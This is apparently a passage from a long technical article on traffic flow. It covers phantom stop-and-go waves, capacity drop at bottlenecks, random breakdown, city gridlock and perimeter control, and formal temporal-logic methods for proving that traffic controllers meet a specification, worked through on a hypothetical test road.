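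Stop-and-go waves can travel farther than any camera site can record. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) shows waves from several countries that kept their structure for tens of kilometres, and some that travelled as far as 50 km.

Many of the Interstate 24 waves may not be phantom jams in the strict sense. Ramps, lane changes and slow vehicles also start waves, and Ji and colleagues say there is still too little data to separate the causes statistically.

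### A hundred cars in the morning rush

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with car makers, extended the ring experiment to Interstate 24. For five mornings, 100 cars with modified cruise control drove in rush-hour traffic with people at the wheel.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a central planner suggested a speed for each car, and a controller in the car followed the suggestion while keeping a safe distance. The planner relied partly on commercial speed data that were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes and roughly half a mile of road. A wave moves a kilometre in three minutes, so it had usually reached the next segment by the time it showed up in the data. The planner had to estimate the wave's current position, with help from the 100 cars, which reported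 their speeds every second.

Some cars ran controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained them in a simulator where a lead car replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24. Behind it came one automated car and then 24 simulated human drivers. They simulated the human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model, choosing parameters that made congested traffic unstable and adding random noise to set off the waves. The controllers are therefore suited to real traffic only as far as real drivers amplify disturbances in a similar way.

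If each of the 24 drivers deepens a dip by 18 percent, as in the unstable example, it grows 54-fold along the line, and the automated car would have to remove 98 percent of it to keep the next group from starting worse off. If each driver deepens it by only 2 percent, removing 38 percent is enough. Real dips stop growing long before they reach 54 times their original size, but the share of controlled cars that a road needs clearly depends on how much the other drivers amplify a dip.

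Work told Route Fifty that 5 percent of cars driving "the right way" is enough to reduce stop-and-go driving substantially. The published figures are more mixed. *Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (2023) reports that the planner's strategy saved over 15 percent of energy in simulations of congestion on Interstate 24 when 4 percent of cars were automated. The 2026 emissions paper by Ji and colleagues reports that the learned controllers cut carbon dioxide by 35 percent in simulation but by 12 to 16 percent based on field data.

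Even the lower figure is uncertain because the savings depend on the models the researchers used to calculate energy use from the cars' speeds and accelerations. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes a later check of those models against real vehicles on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place.

Differences between days are harder to deal with. Ji and colleagues used more than 500,000 trips, reconstructed from nine weeks of camera data. For each trip, they calculated the smoothest drive that had the same start, end and travel time and never fell more than 160 metres behind the original car. Smoothing cut carbon dioxide by 11.6 percent on average, but the daily average ranged from 2.5 to 17.5 percent. Researchers who test several controllers over only five mornings can easily credit a controller with an improvement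 that was due to the day's traffic.

The benchmark also plans each trip with perfect hindsight, yet its average is slightly below the range from the field. Both results can be right, because they used different emission models and the field controllers had no fixed limit on the gap. Still, the benchmark makes it hard to believe that the real cars did better than 12 to 16 percent.

When cars opened gaps in earlier field experiments, other drivers cut in and impatient ones tailgated. Earlier methods needed gaps of up to 320 metres, but smaller gaps may provide much of the benefit. In the benchmark, an allowance of 32 metres gave 6 to 11 percent, depending on the lane. A car that slows to absorb one wave can also start another behind it. On the Dutch A12, lower speed limits meant to dissolve waves sometimes triggered new ones, He and colleagues report.

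### Random drivers in stable traffic

The competing explanation is that drivers' random errors cause the waves, even in stable traffic. No driver holds the pedal perfectly still or judges a gap exactly.

Each of the quick drivers in the table passes on 96 percent of a 20-second oscillation and adds a random one of their own. The typical oscillation is 2.1 times what one driver produces alone after 5 cars and 3.4 times after 25, and it levels off at 3.7 times. In an unstable line, by contrast, a dip in speed grows by a constant percentage per car, so it deepens by more with each car until cars stop.

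Teams in China recorded lines of 25 and 51 cars on closed tracks. Ji and colleagues describe the pattern in these and other data as concave, meaning that the variation in speed grows quickly over the first cars and more slowly further back. This fits accumulating noise better than simple instability, which would at first make the growth speed up from car to car.

Noise can also cause stop-and-go waves in a model that is stable without it. *Spontaneous wave formation in stochastic self-driven particle systems* (2019) shows that this happens if the random errors persist for a while instead of changing at every instant. In *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025), random errors in the perceived distance to the car ahead are enough to cause waves. Uniform flow survives small disturbances in that model, but disturbances beyond a critical size switch the traffic to regular waves. The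 paper compares this with Kapitza's pendulum, where shaking the pivot fast enough also changes which state is stable and lets the pendulum balance upside down.

Treiber and Kesting's *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity* (2017) combines the rival mechanisms of instability and noise in one model, and adds drivers who ignore small changes in the gap. Comparisons with experiments suggest that instability dominates on freeways, while noise and inattention to small changes matter more at low speeds, as in city traffic or among cyclists. On the evidence so far, it seems most plausible that drivers' errors start the waves and instability makes them large. The ring tests can't distinguish instability from noise, because both explanations predict a wave there.

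Whether traffic is stable determines how large a wave a verifier has to allow for. If it is stable, a limit on each driver's errors also limits the size of the waves. If it is unstable, or if its stability is unknown, a cautious proof has to allow for waves that bring traffic to a standstill.

### What a proof can promise about a wave

In unstable traffic, errors in the initial state grow just as disturbances do. With the slow drivers from the table, an error of 1 km/h in the measured speed of one car becomes 10 km/h about 14 cars further back. Measuring ten times as precisely postpones this by another 14 cars, or less than half a minute. *Spontaneous wave formation in stochastic self-driven particle systems* notes that unstable models can even behave chaotically. Real drivers also keep adding new disturbances that no detector could have measured beforehand. Nobody can therefore certify at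 7:00 whether a wave will form at a given place at 7:20.

A wave is much easier to predict once it exists. At the average wave speeds measured on Interstate 24, a wave 3 km downstream of an exit reaches the exit in about 9 to 10 minutes, unless it dissolves or merges with another first. A monitor could use this prediction as a warning.

On the test road, the kinematic wave model leaves the tail of the queue 800 metres short of the exit after half an hour. If a wave forms in the queue and travels past its tail, it shrinks in the model, because 6,000 cars an hour leave the wave and only 4,500 arrive. But according to He and colleagues, the outflow from a wave can be up to 25 percent below capacity, or 4,500 cars an hour on the test road. At that outflow, the wave would keep its size and reach the exit as early as 9 minutes after the lane closed, although the queue itself never gets there.

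This wave would break the specification, which limits density at the exit at every moment. The engineer could allow short breaches, for instance up to two minutes, and prove that none lasts longer. Otherwise the proof has to allow for a wave that may pass at any time from the ninth minute on, and it fails however well the controller manages the queue. A limit on the average length of the queue is less affected by such waves, if Daganzo is right that oscillations hardly change when cars get through.

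The frequency of waves can also be guaranteed, but only with many days of data. Over six days, the number of waves in the innermost lane varied almost threefold at the 24 km/h threshold. If none of 40 mornings had more than a given number of waves, the 3/n rule would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 7.5 percent of mornings exceed that number. This bound holds only while the mix of traffic stays the same. If more drivers switch on a cruise control that amplifies disturbances, the earlier data no longer support it.

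## Capacity drop at bottlenecks and gridlock in city networks

In most of the calculations for the test road, the two open lanes discharged their full capacity of 4,000 vehicles an hour. Real bottlenecks often discharge less than capacity once a queue has formed behind them. Engineers call the difference the capacity drop, and even a small drop pushes the queue past the exit.

### Measuring the drop

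Engineers measure a capacity drop by comparing the flow just downstream of the bottleneck shortly before a queue forms with the flow there while the queue discharges. Traffic further downstream must move freely throughout, because otherwise a second queue ahead, rather than the bottleneck under study, may be reducing the flow.

The drop in flow when a queue forms is small compared with the noise in short counts, so engineers often plot the running total of vehicles and subtract a constant flow from it, which makes a change of a few percent appear as a bend in the line. *Some traffic features at freeway bottlenecks* (Cassidy and Bertini, 1999) found that queues at two bottlenecks in and near Toronto could discharge 10 percent less than the flow before the queue. *Investigation of Some Unresolved Issues in Freeway Capacity* (Agyemang-Duah, 1991) used 52 days of data from a freeway west of Toronto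 and found a drop of 98 cars an hour per lane, which would be 5 percent on the test road.

*Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* lists the capacity drops found in earlier studies. Most lie between 2 and 18 percent, but one study of an on-ramp in San Diego found almost no drop and another found a drop of 25 percent at a merge on the M6 in England. The drop also varies at a single site, ranging from 5 to 18 percent at one merge in San Diego.

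### A longer queue on the test road

With a 10 percent capacity drop, the two open lanes discharge 3,600 vehicles an hour. The queue behind the closure then has a density of 180 vehicles per kilometre, and by the shock-speed formula its tail moves upstream at 6.7 km/h. After 30 minutes the tail is 3.3 km from the closure, having passed the exit at 27 minutes, so the specification fails.

| Capacity drop | Outflow (veh/h) | Tail after 30 minutes (km) | Tail reaches the exit after | Largest inflow that keeps it within 3 km (veh/h) |
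|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,000 | 2.2 | 41 min | 4,680 |
| 5% | 3,800 | 2.8 | 32 min | 4,550 |
| 10% | 3,600 | 3.3 | 27 min | 4,420 |
| 15% | 3,400 | 3.8 | 24 min | 4,280 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 4.5 | 20 min | 4,020 |

The specification fails for any drop above 6.8 percent, and many published drops are larger. The table's figures are for an outflow that falls as soon as the queue forms. If it fell only after 20 minutes, a 10 percent drop would leave the tail at 2.3 km after half an hour, and the specification would hold.

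The kinematic wave model has no capacity drop of its own, but Jin, Gan and Lebacque (2013), in *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop*, add one by changing the rule at the bottleneck. If C is the bottleneck's capacity, Δ the size of the drop and traffic downstream is free, the flow through the bottleneck is

$$q = \begin{cases} \text{demand} & \text{if demand} \le C \\ (1-\Delta)\,C & \text{if demand} > C. \end{cases}$$

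The engineer has to supply Δ, because the model can't predict it.

*Control of a lane-drop bottleneck through variable speed limits* (Jin and Jin, 2018) shows that, with this rule, traffic may be free or congested when arrivals lie between the dropped capacity and the full capacity, depending on how it started. On the test road, 3,800 vehicles an hour can pass the closure at 100 km/h indefinitely, but at that inflow an existing queue keeps growing. To clear it, a controller has to bring arrivals below 3,600 an hour. The sudden fall in outflow also complicates proofs, which are easiest when adding traffic upstream never reduces the flow through the bottleneck.

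Jin and Jin also confirm that holding traffic back upstream of a bottleneck improves the bottleneck's discharge only if there is a capacity drop to avoid. Much of the case for ramp meters and variable speed limits therefore depends on whether the drop is real.

### Why queues discharge slowly

One explanation for the capacity drop is lane changing. A slow car that moves into a faster lane needs time to pick up speed, so a gap opens in front of it. The cars behind can't fill that gap, and it passes through the bottleneck empty. The other explanation is that drivers leaving a queue accelerate late or weakly, even if they stay in their lane.

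Lane changing can't be the only cause of capacity drop. Kai, Horiguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop*, point out that drops also occur in tunnels and sags on single-lane roads. A sag is a place where the road stops descending and begins to climb, and drivers there tend to slow down without noticing.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, base their model on drivers who hesitate before accelerating, often because of a lane change or sharp braking ahead. Suppose a driver in a queue moving at v₀ starts to speed up τ seconds later than usual. By the time both cars have reached the free speed v_f, an extra gap of (v_f − v₀)τ has opened. If a share α of drivers hesitate and the average extra gap is g, the discharge per lane is

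$$q = \frac{v_f}{s_c + \alpha\,g},$$

where s_c is the normal spacing at capacity.

On the test road, s_c is 50 metres. Drivers leave the queue at 25 km/h and accelerate to 100 km/h, so each second a driver hesitates adds 21 metres to the gap ahead. A 10 percent capacity drop requires the average spacing to grow by only 5.6 metres, which happens if one driver in ten starts 2.7 seconds late.

In a queue at a fixed bottleneck, some of these gaps close again. A hesitating driver slows the cars behind, and when the slowdown reaches a driver with an extra gap in front, the gap absorbs part of it. In a moving jam, cars start one after another, each further upstream than the last, so gaps rarely absorb slowdowns this way. Han and colleagues think this is the main reason that moving jams discharge less traffic than standing queues.

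The model was tested with drone recordings from two sites in Nanjing where entering and leaving traffic cross paths. At the first site, 18 to 36 percent of drivers hesitated, for two to three seconds on average. The model's discharge differed from the measured discharge by an average of 2.1 percent at the first site and 1.5 percent at the second.

These errors are small, but the discharge also varied little. Guessing the average discharge for each of the 12 five-minute intervals at the first site would have given an error of 3.4 percent. Han and colleagues also calculated the flow in each interval from hesitation data collected in that same interval. Their results are good evidence that hesitation explains the drop, but nobody knows in advance how many drivers will hesitate.

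Kai and colleagues tested a model for sags and tunnels in which drivers' time gaps grow along the bottleneck and acceleration beyond it is limited. They tested it on ten congestion events at each of four sags on Japanese expressways, but not on any tunnels. The average capacity drop ranged from 5.7 to 11.5 percent between sites, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point at each. The small variation within each site is encouraging for anyone certifying a single site, but the events were not a random sample, because they were chosen partly for having enough data and a queue that covered the whole sag.

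The test road's closure most resembles the lane drops in *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (Hattori and Wada, 2025). The paper's data cover about one hour at one merge in Osaka, where the flow fell from 1,396 to 1,283 vehicles an hour, or 8 percent. In its model, the outflow settles at the lower value in at most about two minutes, compared with about 20 minutes in a related model of a tunnel. The outflow in the Osaka data also stabilised quickly, so it seems reasonable to assume an immediate drop for a lane closure.

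The size of the drop in Hattori and Wada's model depends heavily on how abruptly the lane ends. When two lanes narrow to one and drivers accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the drop is 26 percent if the lane tapers off over 100 metres and 7 percent if it tapers off over 1 km. When three lanes narrow to two over 100 metres, as a road crew might arrange it on the test road, the drop is almost 20 percent, and the queue would stretch back 4.2 km after half an hour. Hattori and Wada have not tested these figures on real roads. If the figures are even roughly right, the placement of the crew's cones matters a great deal to the specification.

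### Bottlenecks without a drop

Most measurements of capacity drop come from a few days of data. In *Two Empirical Tests of Hypercongestion*, the economists Anderson and Davis (2020) compared average flow before and after queues formed at three California bottlenecks, using several hundred days of data. They found no drop at any bottleneck and had enough data to rule out even small drops. They conclude that this raises questions about ramp meters and other measures meant to regulate demand.

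In *Does Hypercongestion Exist?*, an earlier version of the work, Anderson and Davis (2018) propose another explanation for the drops that engineers had found. A stalled car, a lane closure or bad weather reduces a road's capacity and causes a queue at the same time. Someone who sees a queue followed by low flow may then blame the queue, although both have the same cause.

The 2021 study *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* looked again at two of their bottlenecks and one other. It tries to separate the effect of density on flow from the effects of weather, vehicle mix and driver behaviour, which influence both. It uses only the part of each day's occupancy that is predicted by the previous workday's occupancy at about the same time. The previous workday's traffic has no direct influence on today's flow, so today's accidents and rain should have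 little effect on the estimate. Factors that recur at the same hour every day, such as a high share of trucks, may still affect it.

| Bottleneck | Drop from an ordinary fitted curve | Drop after the correction | Anderson and Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Route 24, Oakland | 27.4% | 7.8% | None |
| State Route 91, Riverside | 14.0% | None | Not studied |
| State Route 12, Solano County | 11.5% | 10.9% | None |

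The correction removes most of the drop at the first site and all of it at the second, which partly supports Anderson and Davis. The two remaining drops are not very convincing either. On State Route 24, the study estimates a capacity of 6,141 vehicles an hour where the road narrows to two lanes. That is about 3,070 per lane, far more than other freeways carry, so the counts or the number of lanes may be wrong. The other drop is on State Route 12, which merges with Interstate 80 a little further on. The study cites this merge to explain why flow there keeps falling as density rises, and a queue from the merge could also account for the drop.

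The choice of which flow to use as the "before" value can make capacity appear to drop when it hasn't. If 4,000 vehicles an hour arrive at random and the average flow stays the same when the queue forms, a five-minute count averages 333 vehicles, but the highest of six such counts is typically about 7 percent above that. An engineer who takes the highest count as the capacity will find a drop of more than 6 percent. Vehicles in dense traffic arrive more evenly than this, so the real error is probably smaller.

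Averaging over many days avoids this error but can hide a real drop. Anderson and Davis date the start of a queue from when upstream speeds fall below 30 mph. If the queue was already discharging before speeds fell that far, the pre-queue average includes some of the lower flow. That average may also include minutes when demand was still below capacity. If only 3,650 vehicles an hour arrive before the queue forms and 3,600 leave afterwards, the measured drop is 1 percent, even if the road could have carried 4,000.

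The measured capacity drop at the Japanese sags can depend a lot on how capacity is defined. Kai and colleagues measure the drop from the capacity their model estimates. At two of the sites, the drop is quite different when measured from the average flow in the 15 minutes before breakdown, which they also report.

| Sag | Drop from the model's capacity | Drop from the flow before breakdown |
|---|---|---|
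| Nisshin | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| Semimaru | 9.9% | 8.9% |
| Takasaka | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| Komagawa | 9.5% | 13.5% |

At Takasaka, cars heading for a nearby rest area crowd into one lane and probably slow the discharge further, which makes the model underestimate the capacity.

Some days don't allow a proper comparison. At the bottleneck studied in *Some observed queue discharge features at a freeway bottleneck* (Bertini and Cassidy, 2002), on certain days the queue formed only as another queue from further downstream cleared, so there was no free traffic just before it to compare with. An analyst has to decide whether to leave such days out, and analysts can reasonably disagree.

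Anderson and Davis's finding is a good reason to distrust a standard 10 percent drop, but it doesn't justify assuming no drop on the test road. They studied permanent bottlenecks that commuters pass every day, and they agree that lane closures and stalled vehicles reduce capacity. A sudden closure catches drivers unprepared, and some slow down to look. Until someone has measured the outflow at many such closures, a certificate should allow for a drop.

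### Breakdown at random

The flow at which a queue first forms also varies. Wu and Geistefeldt note that capacity differs between occasions even when outside conditions are the same. Chow, Lu and Qiu (2009), in *Empirical Analysis of Traffic Breakdown Probability Distribution*, define breakdown as average speed falling below a threshold and describe it as a random event that can happen at flows below capacity.

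Brilon, Geistefeldt and Zurlinden (2007), in *Implementing the concept of reliability for highway capacity analysis*, treat capacity as a random variable. They estimate its distribution with the statistical methods engineers use to estimate how long machine parts will last. If traffic breaks down at some flow, that flow was the road's capacity at the time. If traffic keeps moving, the capacity was higher by an unknown amount, just as a part that still works has an unknown amount of life left.

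Capacities on German freeways follow a Weibull distribution, a common choice for lifetimes. The probability that traffic breaks down during one counting interval at flow q is then

$$p(q) = 1 - e^{-(q/b)^a},$$

where b sets the scale and a larger a means less variation. Suppose that for the two open lanes of the test road a is 13 and b is 4,600 vehicles an hour. At 4,000 vehicles an hour, the probability of a breakdown in any five minutes is

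$$1 - e^{-(4{,}000/4{,}600)^{13}} = 1 - e^{-0.16} \approx 15\%.$$

The US Highway Capacity Manual suggests using the flow with a 15 percent breakdown probability as a freeway's capacity, so these numbers fit the test road's capacity of 4,000. If the six such intervals in half an hour are independent, the risk of a breakdown in that time is as follows.

| Flow through the closure (veh/h) | Breakdown within 5 minutes | Breakdown within 30 minutes |
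|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 15% | 62% |
| 3,600 | 4% | 22% |
| 3,200 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 2,800 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

A controller that held traffic at 4,000 vehicles an hour would probably not prevent a queue. For 99 percent confidence that no queue forms within half an hour, it would have to limit the flow to about 2,800 vehicles an hour and turn away more than a third of the traffic.

The test road's specification is much easier to meet because it allows a queue, provided the exit stays clear. With a 10 percent drop in capacity, an inflow of 4,420 vehicles an hour is low enough to meet it, although breakdown is almost certain at that inflow. The controller has to hold back only 80 vehicles an hour instead of 1,700.

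Estimating a capacity distribution requires at least 50 recorded breakdowns, and preferably 100 to 200. A bottleneck that breaks down every weekday provides that many within a year. A lane closure at a particular place may happen only once, so its capacity distribution would have to come from breakdowns at other sites.

In *A Stochastic Approach for Freeway Performance Estimation*, Brilon and Geistefeldt use such distributions to simulate a whole year of traffic, comparing random demand with random capacity. The simulation gives the expected delay and the share of trips that run into congestion. The same method could estimate how often a queue reaches an exit.

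### Gridlock in a district

In a city, a long queue can back up through a junction and block the traffic that crosses it. The crossing traffic then forms its own queue, which may block the next junction. Gridlock occurs when a chain of blocked junctions closes into a loop, so that each queue is blocked by the one ahead of it and none can move.

Predicting gridlock street by street would require a fundamental diagram for every street and the timing of every signal. The network fundamental diagram avoids this by relating the number of vehicles in a district to the district's total flow. Most researchers call it the macroscopic fundamental diagram.

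In 2008, Nikolas Geroliminis and Carlos Daganzo published the first strong evidence that average flow across a city network depends on the average density of vehicles in it. They used data from about 500 fixed detectors and 140 taxis with GPS in about 10 square kilometres of central Yokohama. Plots from single detectors scattered widely, but averaging over all the detectors removed almost all the scatter, and the points fell along a smooth curve. The taxi data, which covered streets without detectors, showed a similar pattern. They also found that the rate at which vehicles finished their trips was nearly proportional to the total flow.

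In a 2019 paper, Allister Loder and colleagues compared more than 40 cities using billions of vehicle observations. They report that the layout of the road and bus networks explains about 90 percent of the differences between cities in the number of vehicles at which flow peaks. A planner could therefore roughly estimate that number for a city that lacks good data, but the estimate would hardly be precise enough for a certificate.

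If trips finish at a rate G(n) when n vehicles are in the district, conservation of vehicles gives

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \text{vehicles entering or starting per hour} - G(n).$$

In a hypothetical district, G rises linearly to 20,000 trips an hour at 5,000 vehicles, then falls linearly to zero at 15,000. When the district holds 5,000 vehicles, new trips begin at a rate of 22,000 an hour, 10 percent more than it can handle.

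| Time since the overload began | Vehicles in the district | Trips finished per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 30 min | 6,700 | 16,600 |
| 60 min | 11,400 | 7,200 |
| 72 min | 15,000 | 0 |

The extra vehicles slow everyone down, so fewer trips finish and the district fills faster. If demand falls to 15,000 trips an hour within 38 minutes, the district recovers. If it falls later, fewer than 15,000 trips an hour are finishing by then, so the number of vehicles keeps rising. Real districts seldom reach a complete standstill, partly because drivers turn back or take another route.

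### Uneven congestion

A single curve works only if congestion is spread fairly evenly. If the example district is split into two equal halves with 2,500 vehicles in each, drivers complete a total of 20,000 trips an hour. With 1,500 vehicles in one half and 3,500 in the other, they complete 6,000 trips an hour in the first and 8,000 in the second. The total is then 14,000, or 30 percent fewer trips with the same number of vehicles.

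This also explains why the curve often has a loop, which engineers call hysteresis. Congestion tends to clear less evenly than it builds up, because the outskirts empty while queues remain in the centre. The district's flow is therefore lower late in the rush hour than it was earlier with the same number of vehicles. Geroliminis and Jie Sun described such loops in freeway networks in 2011.

Detectors also add some unevenness to the measurements. In 2009, Christine Buisson and Cyril Ladier used data from Toulouse to show that the curve changes with the detectors' distance from the traffic signals. A detector close to a stop line has a stationary car over it for much of each red light, so it overstates how full the street is.

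A more serious problem is that evenly spread traffic may not stay that way. Daganzo, Vikash Gayah and Eric Gonzales showed in 2011 that in simple symmetric networks, an even spread of traffic becomes unstable above a critical density. Small differences between streets then grow, and their simulations of large networks ended in complete gridlock. The critical density was considerably higher if some drivers chose their routes based on current traffic. Nobody had yet observed this instability on real streets, perhaps because real drivers adapt more than simulated ones. A verifier would need to know how many drivers adapt their routes to current traffic.

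### Holding cars outside

Perimeter control uses signals at the edge of a district to limit how many vehicles enter, so that the number inside stays near the point of highest flow. In the example, the signals would admit 20,000 vehicles an hour. After an hour of overload, 2,000 vehicles would be waiting outside, but the district would still be completing 20,000 trips an hour. When demand fell to 15,000 an hour, the queue would clear within 24 minutes. Zurich has used its signals this way for years, but most published results come from simulations.

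The controller should adjust the inflow to the number of vehicles inside, because a fixed inflow is safe only if the curve is accurate. If uneven congestion reduces the district's output to 14,000 trips an hour, a fixed inflow of 20,000 will jam it. A controller that counts the vehicles inside would cut the inflow to 14,000 and still keep 5,000 vehicles in the district. This works only if enough of the traffic comes from outside, because the controller can't hold back trips that start within the district.

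The cars waiting at the edge also take up road. At the test road's jam density, 2,000 of them fill almost 17 km of lane. If drivers finish only 14,000 trips an hour in the district, 8,000 cars are waiting after an hour, and they fill 67 km of lane. The district would meet a specification that covers only its own streets even if those queues blocked a motorway exit, so the specification has to include the approach roads.

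## Proving that a controller works in a traffic model

Each calculation for the test road so far has followed one scenario, with a steady inflow and a chosen outflow. A proof that a controller works has to cover every scenario the traffic model allows, and there are infinitely many, because the inflow can change from minute to minute and the queue can start at any length. Computer scientists had the same problem with hardware and software, and developed formal methods that check all of a system's possible behaviours at once. Samuel Coogan, Murat Arcak, Calin Belta and others have adapted these methods to traffic.

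### Writing the requirement as a formula

Linear temporal logic is a language for stating how a system must behave over time. It adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to the usual "and", "or" and "not". In their 2016 article, Coogan and colleagues design signals for a small street network, and one of their requirements is

$$\square\big((x_2 > 30 \,\lor\, x_3 > 30) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,(x_2 \le 10 \,\land\, x_3 \le 10)\big),$$

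where x₂ and x₃ are the numbers of vehicles on two streets. In words, whenever either street holds more than 30 vehicles, there must come a time when both hold 10 or fewer.

The formula sets no deadline, so a controller that takes three hours to clear the streets still satisfies it. Signal temporal logic, a related language, puts time limits on the operators. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the test road's specification becomes

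$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(k_{\text{exit}} \le 60),$$

with times in minutes. The more lenient version, which tolerates a stop-and-go wave that passes within two minutes, is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(k_{\text{exit}} \le 60).$$

At every moment in the half hour, the density at the exit must be 60 or less, or fall to that level within two minutes.

### From traffic to a finite game

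The method starts with a model like the cell transmission model. The number of vehicles on a link can take infinitely many values, so the method divides those values into ranges, such as 0 to 10 and 10 to 20. A choice of one range for each link defines a box, and the boxes are the states of a finite model. For each box and each signal setting, a computer works out which boxes the traffic could be in one time step later, given any starting point in the box and any permitted inflow. The resulting list of boxes is an over-approximation, so it may include some that traffic can't reach.

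The search for a controller is then a game in which the controller picks a signal setting and an opponent picks any of the listed next boxes. The controller wins if the requirement holds whatever the opponent picks. The program translates the formula into a Rabin automaton, a state machine that records progress towards the requirement, such as whether a street has filled up and not yet cleared.

The result is a set of lookup tables that give the signal setting for each box and each state of the automaton. The controller needs to know only which range each queue is in, which helps because detectors measure density only roughly. But if a detector reports the wrong range, the guarantee no longer applies.

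Because the game over-approximates the traffic equations, a controller that wins the game also meets the requirement in the equations. If the search fails, a controller that meets the requirement may still exist, since the opponent may have won with moves that the equations don't allow.

In *Freeway Traffic Control from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Coogan and Arcak modeled two on-ramps, one of them metered, that feed a single freeway link. They required that congestion on the link eventually end for good. With the coarsest division of the traffic states, the search found no starting state from which a controller could guarantee this. After they divided the vehicle counts into ranges of 25, it found a controller that works from 414 of the 1,088 states. A certificate therefore has to list the starting states it covers. For the test road, these must include the traffic on the road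 when the lane closes.

### Bounding the next state with two calculations

Building the finite model requires a bound on where each box can lead. This is easy in a monotone system, where more vehicles now never lead to fewer vehicles anywhere later. If F gives the next state, then

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \le F(x').$$

Calculating the next state from the emptiest and fullest corners of the box is enough, because every other starting point in the box leads to a state between those two results. A road without junctions has this property in the cell transmission model, as long as its capacity is fixed.

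Where a road diverges, though, more vehicles on one branch can lead to fewer on the other. In an example from Coogan and colleagues, link 1 holds 40 vehicles, and half of its traffic goes to link 2 and half to link 3. Links 2 and 3 can each hold 50 vehicles, and at most 20 can leave link 1 per time step. If links 2 and 3 each hold 30 vehicles, 20 leave link 1 and 10 of them reach link 2. If link 3 instead holds 45, it has room for only five more. Drivers waiting to enter it block those behind them, so only 10 vehicles leave link 1 and only five reach link 2.

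Some models let drivers bound for link 2 get past the blockage. This makes the equations monotone and easier to analyse, but such a model would be a poor choice for the test road, because this blocking is the reason for the road's specification.

Fortunately, the effect always has the same direction, since extra vehicles on link 3 can reduce the number on link 2 but never increase it. A system that can be separated into increasing and decreasing influences in this way is called mixed monotone. To find the lowest possible count on link 2, take the low end of the range for everything that raises the count and the high end for everything that lowers it. Formally, let f(x, y) be a function that rises with x, falls with y, and equals F(x) when y = x. If a and b are the emptiest and fullest corners of the box, then for every x in the box

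$$f(a,b) \;\le\; F(x) \;\le\; f(b,a).$$

Evaluating f twice bounds the next state of the whole network, however many links it has. An uncertain inflow enters f in the same way.

The technique also works when the capacity is uncertain. This example uses two successive 1 km cells on one lane of the test road, with a tick of 36 seconds. The capacity is somewhere between 1,800 and 2,000 vehicles an hour, or 18 to 20 per tick, and may vary by place and from tick to tick. Cell A holds 30 to 35 vehicles, and 14 to 16 enter it during the tick. Cell B, downstream of A, holds 20 to 25 vehicles and can accept a fifth of its free space per tick, which is 19 to 20 vehicles. The road beyond B is clear.

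| Vehicles after one tick | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 30 + 14 − 20 = 24 | 35 + 16 − 18 = 33 |
| Cell B | 20 + 18 − 20 = 18 | 25 + 19 − 18 = 26 |

If the capacity were exactly 2,000, B would hold 20 to 24 vehicles after the tick, a narrower range than it started with. Because the capacity is uncertain, the range widens instead. After a second tick, the upper limit for B is 26.8 vehicles, compared with 23.2 if the capacity were known.

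The box also contains states that cannot occur, such as 24 vehicles in A and 18 in B. A falls to 24 only if 20 vehicles cross from A to B, but B falls to 18 only if just 18 cross. The game's opponent can still choose this state. One impossible state does little harm, but such states can accumulate over many steps.

### What the case studies computed

*Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to a main road with four signalised junctions. The table compares this network with the 2016 example and the two ramp-metering examples.

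| Network | Main requirement | States in the finite model |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway merge, 3 links, 1 ramp meter | Congestion after the merge eventually ends for good | 1,088 |
| Freeway with a diverge, 5 links, 2 ramp meters | Congestion on one link ends for good, and very unequal ramp queues even out | 720 |
| Streets, 5 links, 3 signals | Entry queues eventually stay at 30 vehicles or fewer, and full streets clear | 27,648 |
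| Main road with cross streets, 10 links, 4 signals | Main-road links eventually stay at 30 vehicles or fewer, and cross streets keep getting green | 6,528 |

The computation took about 44 minutes on a laptop for the five-link street network and about 47 for the ten-link network. Almost all of that time was spent preparing and solving the game. Bounding the next states took only 35 and 22 seconds, respectively. A method that computes the reachable states exactly would have needed up to 96 million intersection calculations for the smaller network. Once the tables exist, running the controller takes hardly any computing power.

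Both signal controllers meet their requirements from any starting state in the model. In a simulation of the ten-link network, three of the four main-road links repeatedly filled up under a fixed signal plan, while the synthesised controller kept them from becoming congested. The fixed plan was deliberately simple, so the comparison doesn't show that the controller would outperform a well-tuned fixed plan.

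Size is the main obstacle to using the method in a city. Each additional link multiplies the number of boxes, so ten links with four ranges each give over a million. Coogan and colleagues needed only 408 boxes because they used large ones where there is little traffic. With 16 possible signal settings, that gives the 6,528 states in the table. Ten links was also the largest network that the 2016 article could report, whereas Google's project in Boston alone covers 114 intersections.

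### Checking only the worst inflow

Sadraddini and Belta (2017), in *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems*, use no boxes. They assume that the system is monotone and that the inflow has a known maximum, such as the rush-hour flow at every entrance at once. They also consider only requirements that stay satisfied when there are fewer vehicles. A series of signal settings that meets such a requirement at the maximum inflow therefore also meets it at any lower inflow, so an optimisation program has to consider only the maximum.

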